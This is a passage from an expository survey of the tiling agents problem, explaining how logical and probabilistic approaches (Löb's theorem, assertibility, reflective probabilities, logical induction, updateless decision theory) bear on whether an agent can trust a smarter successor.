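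The last requirement concerns provers outside the agent. If another computer with the same theory reports a proof that a circuit is safe, an agent that uses F(0) still has to check the proof, as Weaver's machine M does. An agent that uses PAκ does slightly better, because it can conclude that the circuit is safe if κ > 0. But it cannot prove that κ > 0, and κ doesn't appear in the claim about the circuit. So it can trust the other computer to choose successors and still be unable to accept its report about a circuit without checking the proof.

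In the discussion below *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Wei Dai suggested a way to win the doubling game without new axioms. The player contains a description of its own behaviour and doubles when it can prove that the program on offer behaves the same way, so it can accept exact copies and faster versions of itself. Yudkowsky replied that he and Herreshoff had considered approaches of this kind, and that all of those broke the naturalistic principle because a copy that the agent built out of transistors would not get the same special treatment. He also wanted agents to be able to approve smarter successors, as the Vingean principle requires.

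## Does a weaker notion of trust avoid the obstacle?

Another approach keeps the agent's axioms and changes what it must conclude before handing over control. Because A0 acts only on proofs, A1 can prove that whatever A0 does will be provably safe, though not that it will be safe. If provable safety were enough, A1 could build A0.

### Provably provably good

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a repair like this, in which an agent may act once it has proved that the result will be good, or provably good, or provably provably good, with any number of "provably"s. This does no harm if the agent's theory is sound, because anything a sound theory proves to be provable is provable, and therefore true.

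A problem arises when A1 has to approve a successor that follows the same rule. If A0 may use at most two "provably"s, A1 can show that the result will be good with at most three in front, since A0's own proof adds one. A1 therefore needs an allowance of three and its predecessor needs four, so the allowance again counts down with each successor. If A0 has no limit, A1 knows that A0 will use some number of "provably"s but not which number, so it can prove only that "for some n, the result will be good with n 'provably's in front". The rule requires a proof with a particular n, so A1 cannot act. Designers could let agents act on the "for some n" statement too, but A1 would then have to approve successors that do the same, which would start a new count on top of the old one.

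Weaver describes a simpler failure, suggested by Cameron Freer. A machine M may switch on a circuit if it proves any one of φ, □φ, □□φ and so on. M proves "φ or □φ" but doesn't prove either part, so it has to leave the circuit off, even though either part would permit switching it on.

M cannot ignore the word "provably" either. PA proves the statement "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0=1". Removing "PA proves" from both halves of that statement gives "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which is equivalent to the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

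### Assertible, but not released

Weaver replaced provability with assertibility, a broader notion. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any one formal system. He added a symbol for "assertible" to the agent's theory, along with axioms governing its use. One axiom, called capture, lets the agent infer "φ is assertible" from φ. Another makes a general statement assertible if each of its cases is.

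He left out the reverse step, called release, which goes from "φ is assertible" to φ. Accepting release would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that rely on release. A version of the liar paradox shows the danger. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible".

1. Suppose L is true. By capture, L is assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false.
2. By release, if L were assertible, it would be true. It is false, so L is not assertible.
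3. But that is what L means, so L is true as well.

Without release, the argument stops harmlessly after line 1. Weaver also had to give up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because that assumption would let the system prove that 0=1 is assertible.

In return, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The argument is by induction on the lines of a proof. An extra axiom makes the main axioms assertible, capture makes the extra axiom assertible, and each inference from assertible lines gives another assertible line. Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because the system concludes only that its theorems are assertible, not that they are true.

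Weaver then changed M's licence so that whenever M may act on φ, it may also act on "φ is assertible". When M's assistant reports a proof of φ, M can conclude that φ is assertible and switch on the circuit without reading the proof. Freer's example also works, since "φ or □φ" implies that φ is assertible. M can even act on a general claim when it knows only that each case is provable.

Weaver proved that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system will never prove that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. This gives the designers a good reason to adopt the new licence, but M itself has much weaker grounds for relying on it. As Weaver notes, any model of the original theory can be made a model of the new one by counting every sentence as assertible, even 0=1. M therefore cannot prove that 0=1 is not assertible. It affirms its own soundness in terms of assertibility,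 but for all it can prove, every sentence is assertible.

Weaver found it harder to justify letting the assistant act on its own, because M must then vouch in advance for every judgement the assistant will make. M can show only that a good result is assertible, and each further handover adds another "assertible", just as each one added another "provably" before.

His solution was to leave the number of "assertible"s unspecified. The first agent acts if it can prove the statement "the result is good" with κ₁ "assertible"s in front of it, the second agent needs κ₂, and so on. All the agents reason in the same system, which has new axioms setting κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. The first agent can approve the second because trusting the second agent's proof adds one "assertible" to the κ₂ already there, which makes κ₁.

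κ₁ can't be an ordinary whole number, because counting down from a whole number always ends. The axioms are still consistent, since a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and suitable numbers exist for any finite selection. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large unspecified number. He admits that this solution is nonstandard, but doubts that there is a standard one without changing the problem.

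### A chocolate or a successor

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, changed the agent's standard for a good successor instead. He used a problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an online post by cousin_it. Someone either offers a program, X, a chocolate, or shows it the code of another program, Y, and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X should take the chocolate, and so should every program that X accepts, every program that those programs accept, and so on.

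The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts any successor it can prove is good, where a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. To avoid circularity, Payor defines this using finite chains of programs in which each program accepts the next. X is good if every program in every such chain starting with X takes the chocolate.

Now someone shows X its own code. X can prove that it takes the chocolate, so it still has to prove that it accepts only good successors. It accepts Y exactly when Y is provably good, so it needs to prove, for every Y, that if Y is provably good, then Y is good. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, X can prove that Y is not good, so the statement reduces to "if a contradiction is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, X can prove this only if its theory is inconsistent.

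Payor's change is to ask only that later successors be provably good. If we write good′ for the new standard, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Original design | Payor's design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for X | X takes the chocolate, and every Y it accepts is good | X takes the chocolate, and every Y it accepts is provably good′ |
| X accepts Y if | X's theory proves that Y is good | X's theory proves that Y is good′ |
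| To accept itself, X must prove | If Y is provably good, then Y is good | If Y is provably good′, then Y is provably good′ |

The last statement in the right-hand column is trivial, so X accepts itself. The definition of good′ refers to itself, but only inside "provably", so the method that produced Henkin's sentence "I am provable" can produce it too.

This also avoids having to count "provably"s. Suppose X accepts Y, Y accepts Z, and Z accepts a fourth program. X has proved that Y will take the chocolate, but it can show only that Z will provably take it and that the fourth program will provably provably take it. The number of "provably"s still grows along the chain, but good′ covers every number, so X never has to specify one.

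Someone who trusts X's theory can conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate by removing one "provably" after another, but X cannot. The design therefore depends on the designers choosing a sound theory, not just a consistent one. Suppose X uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent, but it proves that every statement is provable in it. X would then accept any program that it could show takes the chocolate, even one that accepts successors that refuse it.

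Payor checked that his design accepts more than copies of itself. It accepts the original design and every successor that the original design accepts. A reader noted that agents would accept each other even if different programmers constructed different versions of good′, because Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent.

But under this design, X cannot approve a program that accepts Y on proving that Y is provably good′, rather than that Y is good′. To approve it, X would have to show that whatever is provably provably good′ is provably good′, which Löb's theorem prevents. If the theory is sound, though, this program is as safe as one that proves directly that Y is good′. *Working through a small tiling result* acknowledges that X still cannot trust its own theory in general.

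The same change brings back the procrastination paradox if the task can always wait. Suppose we call a program good′ if it presses a button or hands over to a successor that is provably good′. Let W be a program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. W is good′ exactly when W is provably good′, just as Henkin's sentence is true exactly when it is provable. By Löb's theorem, W is provably good′. An agent with a sound theory would therefore accept W, and nobody would ever press the button. The chocolate problem avoids this because each program must itself take the chocolate.

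Payor calls the result brittle and says someone had suggested the basic idea online 13 years earlier. The result works because he could insert an extra "provably" just before the successor searches for a proof. He thinks a better theory of self-trust should produce this step without a designer having to find the right place for it. He also hopes the idea applies to successors that do not search for proofs in the same way as their predecessors, but he has not shown this.

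### Each proof and all proofs

Payor's agent needs to know that each of its later successors will come with a proof of safety, but it does not need one proof that they are all safe. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), the logician Sergei Artemov draws the same distinction for consistency. He contrasts "for all D there is a proof that D is consistent" with "there is a proof that for all D, D is consistent", where D is any derivation in PA. Gödel's theorem rules out a PA proof of the usual consistency formula, which has the second form, but Artemov proves the first form in PA.

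His method is a program that takes any derivation D and produces a PA proof that D does not end in 0=1. D contains finitely many formulas, so their complexity has a limit. PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its formulas at once. The proof uses a truth definition that covers the formulas in D to show that every line of D is true, so 0=1 is not among them. PA can also prove that this program always succeeds.

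Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that this is what consistency originally meant, so PA does prove its own consistency. He concludes that logic does not prevent an AI from verifying its "actual derivations". This is correct for a derivation the AI already has. But A1 has to decide whether to trust A0 before A0 has derived anything, and it cannot run Artemov's program on proofs that do not exist yet. Even knowing that the program would succeed on each proof, A1 cannot conclude that all of them will be free of contradiction.

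*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows how little this kind of proof assumes. Suppose a claim covers every number and a calculation can check each case. Then PA proves that each case is provable exactly when it proves "if PA is consistent, every case is true". When the claim is that PA is consistent, this conditional becomes the tautology "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". There is also a shorter proof that needs no definitions of truth. If a derivation D in PA does not prove 0=1, a calculation shows this. If D does prove 0=1, PA proves everything, including that D does not prove 0=1. Artemov rejects this shortcut as a trick and requires an argument that would convince a mathematician. The difference may matter to a person who wants a reason to believe that PA is consistent, but an agent that checks only formal proofs would accept either version.

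Gadsby also found a limit that matches the one in Payor's design. For any number y and statement φ, PA can prove "if y codes a proof of φ, then φ", and it can prove that it can do this in every case. For each y separately, PA can also prove "if y codes a proof that 0=1 is provable, then 0=1", but it cannot prove that it can do this for every y. Trust in individual proofs therefore does not extend to proofs about what is provable, which is why Payor's agent refuses the program with the extra "provably".

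### Does limiting the length of proofs help?

Payor suspects that the original design fails because it needs a single proof of fixed length to show that later proofs of any length are reliable. In his own design, a new proof of suitable length is available for each successor. He has no precise account of why this should matter, but suggests that Löb's theorem would not apply to an agent with a separate proof of trust for each limit on proof length.

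PA has these separate proofs, but when one proof has to cover every limit, the obstacle returns through Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch's argument also shows how large the limits have to be. Like Löb, he uses self-reference. For each number k, he builds a sentence that means "if this sentence has a short enough proof, then p(k)", and he proves these sentences for all large k in a single argument.

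That argument has the same length for every k. Deriving the sentence for a particular k adds only a few lines containing k, which take roughly as many symbols as k has digits. The resulting proof is short enough if the length limit grows somewhat faster than the number of digits in k. Critch also has to allow for the extra symbols a theory needs to describe its own proofs, but he expects that in a well-designed system this will lengthen them only by a constant factor.

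Suppose a computer numbers its possible plans and limits the length of proofs about plan k, in symbols, to the square of the number of digits in k. For a plan with a 1,000-digit number, the limit is a million symbols. If the computer could prove, for all plans at once, that a plan is safe whenever it has a safety proof within the limit, it could also prove that every plan beyond a certain number is safe, including any that are obviously unsafe.

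### Agents that do not know what they believe

If an agent's beliefs are not the theorems of a formal theory, its designers can change the rules of belief. Löb's theorem applies to belief as well as proof if the agent can form self-referential sentences and its beliefs have the three properties that Löb's argument needs from provability. One of these is positive introspection, which means that if the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

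*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that several standard logics of belief meet these conditions and also include the principle that the agent never believes a contradiction. An agent using such a logic believes that it has no contradictory beliefs. It therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because it takes the "if" part to be false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

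The paper proposes two logics without positive introspection, so an agent may believe that a bridge is safe without believing that it believes this. In the stronger logic, an agent believes something only if its other beliefs allow that it might know it. The weaker logic requires only that the agent's evidence allow this. Both logics also drop negative introspection, the principle that an agent who does not believe something believes that it does not believe it. The paper defends these losses as realistic for agents that, like people, have incomplete information and should not assume that all their beliefs are knowledge.

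An agent that reasons in PA cannot give up positive introspection, because PA proves every instance of □φ → □□φ, where □φ means that PA proves φ. To give it up, the designers would have to build an agent whose beliefs work quite differently from proofs, and then find another way to show that its successors' beliefs are reliable.

A more serious problem is that the logics keep both the principle that whatever an agent knows is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, so the agent would not know N. The agent therefore does not know N. This is what N means, so we have proved N, and by the rule the agent knows N, which is a contradiction.

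Logicians call this the knower paradox. It resembles Weaver's argument against release and does not use positive introspection. The paper maintains that realistic agents can form self-referential sentences, so although its logics block Löb's theorem, they are inconsistent for the agents they are meant to describe. Giving up the principle that whatever is known is true would block the paradox, but the paper leaves that option to later work because it would go against "the entire history of Western philosophical thought".

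## Do probabilities remove the obstacle?

An agent that reasons with probabilities can know its own beliefs almost exactly, so it doesn't have to give up introspection to avoid Löb's theorem. In the long run, it can also trust its future beliefs. But a sequence of such agents can still put off a task forever, and trusting a successor's beliefs is not enough to trust its actions.

Probability theory in its usual form doesn't help much, because it assumes an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would know what its successor's code does in every situation, so it wouldn't need to trust the successor. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares wrote in a 2015 MIRI abstract that the standard framework of expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle. An agent that has to trust a smarter successor needs probabilities for mathematical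 statements, including statements about its own probabilities.

### Knowing your own probabilities, almost

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent and reasonably expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could write "this sentence is not true" in it. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two usual responses. One is to discuss a language's truths only in a second, richer language, and the other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The second response leaves many useful statements in a language about itself undefined, along with the paradoxes.

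Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proposed a third response in 2013. Their language contains a symbol P for the probabilities that the system itself assigns to sentences. Ideally, the system would know these probabilities exactly. The four researchers showed that it can have something slightly weaker, which they called a reflection principle:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

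The P inside the brackets is the system's own name for its probabilities. If the system gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70%, it is certain that this probability is between 69% and 71%, and also that it is between 69.99% and 70.01%. It can know the figure to within any margin, however small, but may be unsure that it is exactly 70%.

Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," to show why the margin is needed.

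- If the system gave W more than 30%, it would be certain that it did. It would then be certain that W is false and give it 0%.
- If it gave W less than 30%, it would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that W is true and give it 100%.
- So it must give W exactly 30%.

W says that the system assigns W a probability below 30%. If the system assigns it exactly 30%, W is false. A system with access to its exact probability would then lower it to 0%, which would make W true. The reflective system has only the information that its probability for W lies in every interval around 30%. It assigns a 30% chance to that probability being slightly below 30%, and a 70% chance to it not being below. Since W is true exactly when the probability is below 30%, 30% is the right probability for W.

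The system can be sure that a probability lies in every interval around 30% and still be unsure whether it is exactly 30%. This is possible because the system's axioms leave room for extra numbers, including some that differ from 30% by less than any ordinary fraction. Extra numbers are also the reason PA can't rule out misleading "proofs".

Christiano brought the idea to a workshop, where the group spent most of the week proving that one version after another would fail. A version that looked as if it might work emerged a day after the workshop was supposed to end. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but it does not show how to compute them. Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved, and that resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself.

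Löb's theorem itself does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, which gave some reason for hope. Demski and colleagues credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who made it a month after the first draft appeared but did not show that any agent could use it to trust a successor.

### The system cannot believe its own principle

The reflection principle describes the system from outside. A predecessor would have to believe the principle to rely on it, whether for itself or for a successor of the same design. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the predecessor can't believe it, even tentatively.

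Let R be the claim that the system's probabilities are coherent (they obey the usual laws and give every theorem probability 1) and satisfy the reflection principle. Suppose the system gives R some positive probability, perhaps only 1%. We can then construct a sentence G that means "the system is not certain that if R, then G".

1. Suppose R is true and the system is not certain that if R, then G. By the reflection principle, it is certain that it lacks this certainty. But that is what G means, so it is certain of G, and therefore certain that if R, then G. This is a contradiction.
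2. So if R is true, the system is certain that if R, then G, which makes G false. The system can follow this argument, so it is certain that if R is true, G is false.
3. It gives R some chance of being true. In those cases G is false, so it is not certain that if R, then G.
4. The system does in fact obey the reflection principle, so it is certain that it lacks this certainty. It is therefore certain of G, and of "if R, then G", which contradicts line 3.

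This post came out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein on a system that would start with a little confidence in its own reflection principle and become more confident by repeatedly updating on the assumption that the principle holds. The proof rules that out. A weaker principle might still work. Commenters discussed one that allows a small error, but Christiano suspected that a similar paradox would rule it out if the error had to be the same for every sentence.

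The principle also barely constrains what an agent believes about actions it won't take. One reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example with a sentence that means "you assign this less than 10%", to which a reflective system assigns a probability of 10%. Action A pays $10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, and action B always pays $5. A should be worth $9. But an agent that judges each action by supposing it takes that action might believe the sentence would probably be true if it chose A, and so choose B. Since it is certain it won't choose A, its belief about what would happen if it did can be badly wrong without breaking any of the rules.

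### The button is still not pressed

Fallenstein and Soares cite Fallenstein's 2014 note, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, for a proof that the procrastination paradox comes back in this system. A simple case shows why. An endless line of agents all use the same reflective probabilities, and each agent presses the button unless it is at least 99% sure that a later agent will.

Suppose agent 5 is less than 99% sure that a later agent will press the button. Then the probability that someone after agent 6 presses it must also be below 99%, and by the reflection principle the system is certain of this. Under its rule, agent 6 would then press, so agent 5 should have been certain that a later agent would press, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every agent, so each leaves the button to a later one, as with reflective oracles. *reflective oracles and the procrastination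 paradox* notes that these oracles grew out of Christiano's logic and that both were candidates for solving the tiling problem.

The beliefs that lead to this are strange but coherent. If the system puts the probability of a later press above 99%, it is also certain, for each particular step, that nobody presses at that step. This leaves no ordinary step at which the press could happen. Herreshoff's theories had the same defect in what they proved about contradictions in ZF.

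### When the proposer knows more than the checker

Probability also brings a difficulty that proof-based agents don't have. A proof that an action will achieve the goal is valid no matter who found it or why. But an estimate that an action is good on average may be worthless if whoever proposed the action knows something that whoever made the estimate doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes a verifier that accepts any action whose expected payoff is at least $20. One possible action pays $50 if a hidden coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. Its expected payoff is $30 (the paper prints $25, but the argument is unaffected), so the verifier will accept it. But the suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only on tails, so the agent gets $10 every time it acts.

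The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but it averaged over all tosses instead of only those on which the suggester would propose the action. If doing nothing is worth $20, the agent now gets $20 on heads and $10 on tails, or $15 on average, and would have done better to ignore the suggester. The design's protection against bad suggesters depended on the verifier accepting only proofs about what an action is actually worth.

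To repair this, the verifier could treat the proposal as evidence and estimate the action's value given that this suggester proposed it. If the suggester were hostile, the action would be worth $10, and the verifier would reject it. A helpful suggester would propose the action only on heads, so the action would be worth $50. But to tell which kind of suggester it has, the verifier must know what the suggester wants and roughly what the suggester knows. When the suggester is a smarter successor, this is the original question of trust again, now split into whether the successor's beliefs are better than the verifier's and whether the successor will use them well. Logical induction answers the first part well.

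### A market in mathematical statements

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI introduced the method in *Logical Induction* (2016). They were looking for a standard of good reasoning that a computer with limited time could meet. Traditional arguments for obeying the laws of probability say that if your probabilities break them, a bookmaker can offer you bets that you will accept and that together are sure to lose you money. This test is far too hard to pass in mathematics, because a bookmaker who knew every theorem could take money from anyone unsure whether a large number is prime.

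Garrabrant and colleagues limited the bookmaker's computing time. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share on day n is the reasoner's probability for that statement, written P_n(φ). Traders buy and sell shares while a separate process proves theorems. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

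Suppose that each day the market prices a new claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, and nobody can check the digit until much later. If the price were always 50 cents, a simple trader could sell every day and, as far as anyone knows about the digits of π, would win about nine times in ten. Its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless a quick calculation can predict the digits better. The researchers also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day it takes a growing collection of traders, gives each a budget, and searches for prices at which their combined trades can't make money. It would be far too slow to use on any real computer, but unlike the 2013 system, it is computable.

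The inductor also handles sentences like W. Suppose each day has a sentence that means "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price were 20 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, while at 40 cents it would be false and they would sell. The price ends up so close to 30 cents that no trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below. The inductor's estimates of its own prices don't have to be exact, and they improve over time.

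### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short account of the work, list strong trust in their own reasoning among the properties of logical inductors. The theorem behind this concerns a sequence of statements, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, that a computer can write down quickly, and a later day f(n) for each day n. Roughly, it is

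P_n(φ_n | P_f(n)(φ_n) > p) ≳ p

The left side is the probability the inductor gives φ_n today, conditional on its giving φ_n a probability above p on the later day. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". For example, conditional on its later giving a probability above 90% to the claim that a bridge design is sound, the inductor gives that claim at least about 90% today. It does not need to have the later reasoning or repeat the work.

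The exact statement replaces the sharp condition "greater than p" with a gradual one:

E_n[1(φ_n) × I_n] ≳ p_n × E_n[I_n]

E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. I_n measures how clearly the later price exceeds p_n. It is 0 if the price is at most p_n, 1 if the price exceeds p_n by more than a small chosen margin, and rises linearly in between. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 would cause problems for sentences like W, whose prices sit right on the threshold. Dividing both sides by E_n[I_n] gives the rough version, as long as E_n[I_n] is not too small.

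The proof is based on a trading argument. Suppose the inductor kept selling shares for 70 cents when they would clearly trade above 90 cents later. A trader could buy them, wait, sell them and make at least 20 cents each time, forever. Since no trader can make unlimited profits from the inductor, gaps like this have to disappear. A related theorem shows that today's price approaches the price the inductor expects to set later, so the inductor can't predict whether its price will rise or fall.

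This is much of what Weaver's machine M was missing. M could not infer φ from "my assistant has proved φ", but an inductor that believes it will be 99% sure of φ can become about 99% sure of φ now. This step avoids Löb's theorem because it is never quite certain and need not hold every day.

The theorem guarantees a small error only in the limit, with no date by which it must be reached. A designer who has to decide on day 1,000 whether to hand control to a particular successor therefore learns nothing definite from it. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor, because a finite run of bad prices can lose only a finite amount of money.

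The guarantee is also weak for later beliefs that now seem very unlikely, even though an agent most needs to rely on its later beliefs when they bring surprising bad news. If an inductor assigns a one-in-a-million chance to later believing a bridge is unsafe, E_n[I_n] is at most about one in a million. An error of one in a thousand, which would hardly matter in most cases, is then a thousand times larger than the quantity it affects.

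The theorem is also limited to beliefs. The suggester who had seen the coin had better beliefs than the verifier, but the verifier would still have been wrong to accept the proposal. An inductor's beliefs about what would happen if it took some action may also be bad. Traders who bet on what will happen if the bridge closes can be proved wrong only if it closes. If the agent never closes it, an unreasonable price can persist, and that price may be why the agent never closes it.

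The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has suggested that another kind of reasoner, a heuristic estimator, may escape limits like Löb's. It takes a quantity Y and an argument π, which can fall well short of a proof, and returns a best guess, G(Y | π). For example, if two parts of a program each fail in 10% of cases, it might guess that both fail in 1%, and revise the guess if someone points out that they share a power supply. ARC wants such an estimator to be unable to predict its own errors, which means that

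G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

This is a modest kind of self-trust. By the estimator's own estimate, its errors average out to zero, but its estimate of any particular Y may still be wrong. Löb's argument needs a guarantee that each belief of a certain kind is true, so it may not apply here. However, when ARC described this property and some stronger ones in 2024, it had no algorithm that satisfied them all.

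### Why an agent might want to be different

Recent work on tiling starts from decisions instead of beliefs. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. To show that a design tiles, they have to show that an agent with that design never wants to change how it will decide later.

Many ordinary agents do want to. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

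½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that acts on its latest information will refuse. If it foresees this, it would want to rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays. It disagrees with its later self about what to do, even though nothing is wrong with its logic or knowledge.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and it removes this disagreement. An updateless agent asks which response to its situation it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In symbols, when it observes o, it takes the action a that maximises

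E(u | I respond to o with a)

where u is its utility and the expectation uses its original probabilities (its prior) and not the ones it has after seeing o. It pays Omega the $10, and had no reason to rewrite itself beforehand.

The very simple tiling theorem for an agent that plans every response in one enormous calculation applies to a later version of UDT. In Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, the agent works out each response only when it needs it. This is more realistic, and it means an earlier decision-maker has to rely on a later one. The agent can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, though it is told which try it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it assigns probability q to its other self choosing green, green is worth 10q and red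 is worth 5(1 − q), so it chooses red whenever q is below one third. It could be stuck with $5 because each self expects the other to choose red. An agent that foresaw this would have good reason to modify itself.

### The theorem

The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* is that, on certain assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. Take the AI that schedules railway repairs. In the morning it could rewire itself so that it will automatically close a bridge if a flood warning arrives in the afternoon. Or it could leave its code alone and decide when the warning comes. The proof compares the two:

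1. Rewiring itself to close the bridge is worth the same as going through the motions of rewiring and then closing the bridge by choice. Demski and colleagues call this fairness. Their example is a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action and an afternoon response, leaving out morning actions that modify the agent.
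3. The agent expects to do at least as well if all it knows about the afternoon is that it will make the response from the best combination, whichever that is. This is the assumption of "faith in joint argmax".
4. That response is also the one the agent's rule would pick if it considered the afternoon alone. This rules out traps like the red and green buttons.
5. The agent knows that it will follow its rule in the afternoon, so it can stop supposing this separately. What remains is the value of the best morning action that leaves its code alone.

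So rewiring is worth no more than the best alternative. The argument respects the Vingean principle because the agent never has to work out whether it will close the bridge. It also avoids Löb's theorem, because the agent concludes only that, judging by its own probabilities, it can't gain by interfering, not that its later decision will be correct.

Because the theorem includes the word "strictly", an agent that expects to do equally well either way might still modify itself. More importantly, an agent may see no reason to change its design only because its beliefs are wrong. If the scheduler's prior assigns zero probability to floods, the scheduler may never expect a rule for closing the bridge to help. The theorem still applies, so the scheduler will keep its flawed design.

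### What the agent has to know already

Some of the assumptions are restrictions on the world. Fairness fails whenever others care about how an agent thinks as well as what it does. For example, each of Critch's programs cooperates only if it can find a short proof that the other will. A program that always cooperates, but whose code is too tangled for a short proof, would be treated worse than a tidy one that behaves identically, so it would have a reason to simplify its code. The theorem also allows a modification to change only one later response, which can't itself be a modification. This excludes the long chains of rewrites that made people worry about self-improvement. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this limit a good deal, though not completely. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was wise, because at any given time most of the consequences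 are still to come.

Faith in joint argmax is harder to accept. Suppose the agent's probabilities make closing the bridge worth 10 and leaving it open worth 8, so its rule will close the bridge. But finding these values may take a long calculation, and in the morning the agent might know only that it will pick the better option. If it values "whatever I pick" at 9, it will prefer to rewire itself to close the bridge, which is worth 10. To avoid this, it has to value its unknown choice at 10. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

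A logically omniscient agent, one that had already finished every calculation, would not have this difficulty, but it would also have little use for a smarter successor. The theorem explains why an agent would keep its present design, whereas the original aim was for an agent to approve successors that reason better than it does. An agent with limited time may have excellent reasons to change itself, such as a faster way to search for repairs, and a good theory would have to allow those changes.

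The proof also relies on the agent having expectations about its own expectations. The reflective system of 2013 could in principle supply these, but nobody can compute it. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction instead, but the inductor's prior creates a problem. A UDT agent does what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything, so its later actions would depend on almost arbitrary beliefs.

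Demski and colleagues use another version of counterfactual mugging to explain when an updateless agent should use new information. Omega's coin is now biased by an unknown amount, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the practice tosses and pay regardless. An updateless agent therefore does use new information, except where it has a reason to have committed itself in advance. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

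UDT has to average over all the belief states the agent might reach, and part of the difficulty is the length of the sentences needed to describe them. On any given day, a logical inductor has prices for a finite list of sentences, and a sentence that stated all those prices would be longer than any on the list. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat found a way to extend the prices to these longer sentences so that each day's price changes look like an ordinary update on new evidence. But his conditions are too easy to meet, because an inductor can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. In earlier work with Martín Soto, Demski defined a version of UDT for agents like these, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

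### Being wrong less and less often

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption of faith slightly. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it will prefer a self-modification by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof don't magnify the error. In the bridge example, the agent valued its own choice at 9 instead of 10, so it preferred rewiring by 1.

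The error then has to shrink, so the follow-up uses a type of learning agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer described in 2023. The agent considers hypotheses that each specify an action to take and a predicted reward. It tests those that predict more reward than it expects to get, and stops using those that repeatedly predict too much. If it faces the same kind of decision repeatedly, the average error goes to zero.

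An agent's average error can go to zero even if it keeps making serious errors forever. Suppose it makes a bad choice at decisions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million decisions it has made only seven bad choices, so its average error is tiny, but it will always make another. That would be an excellent record for most choices, but if one of the seven was a decision to replace its own decision rule, the same agent may make no later decisions to average over. Fallenstein worried that one failure among a million small changes might be permanent, and a result about averages doesn't rule that out.

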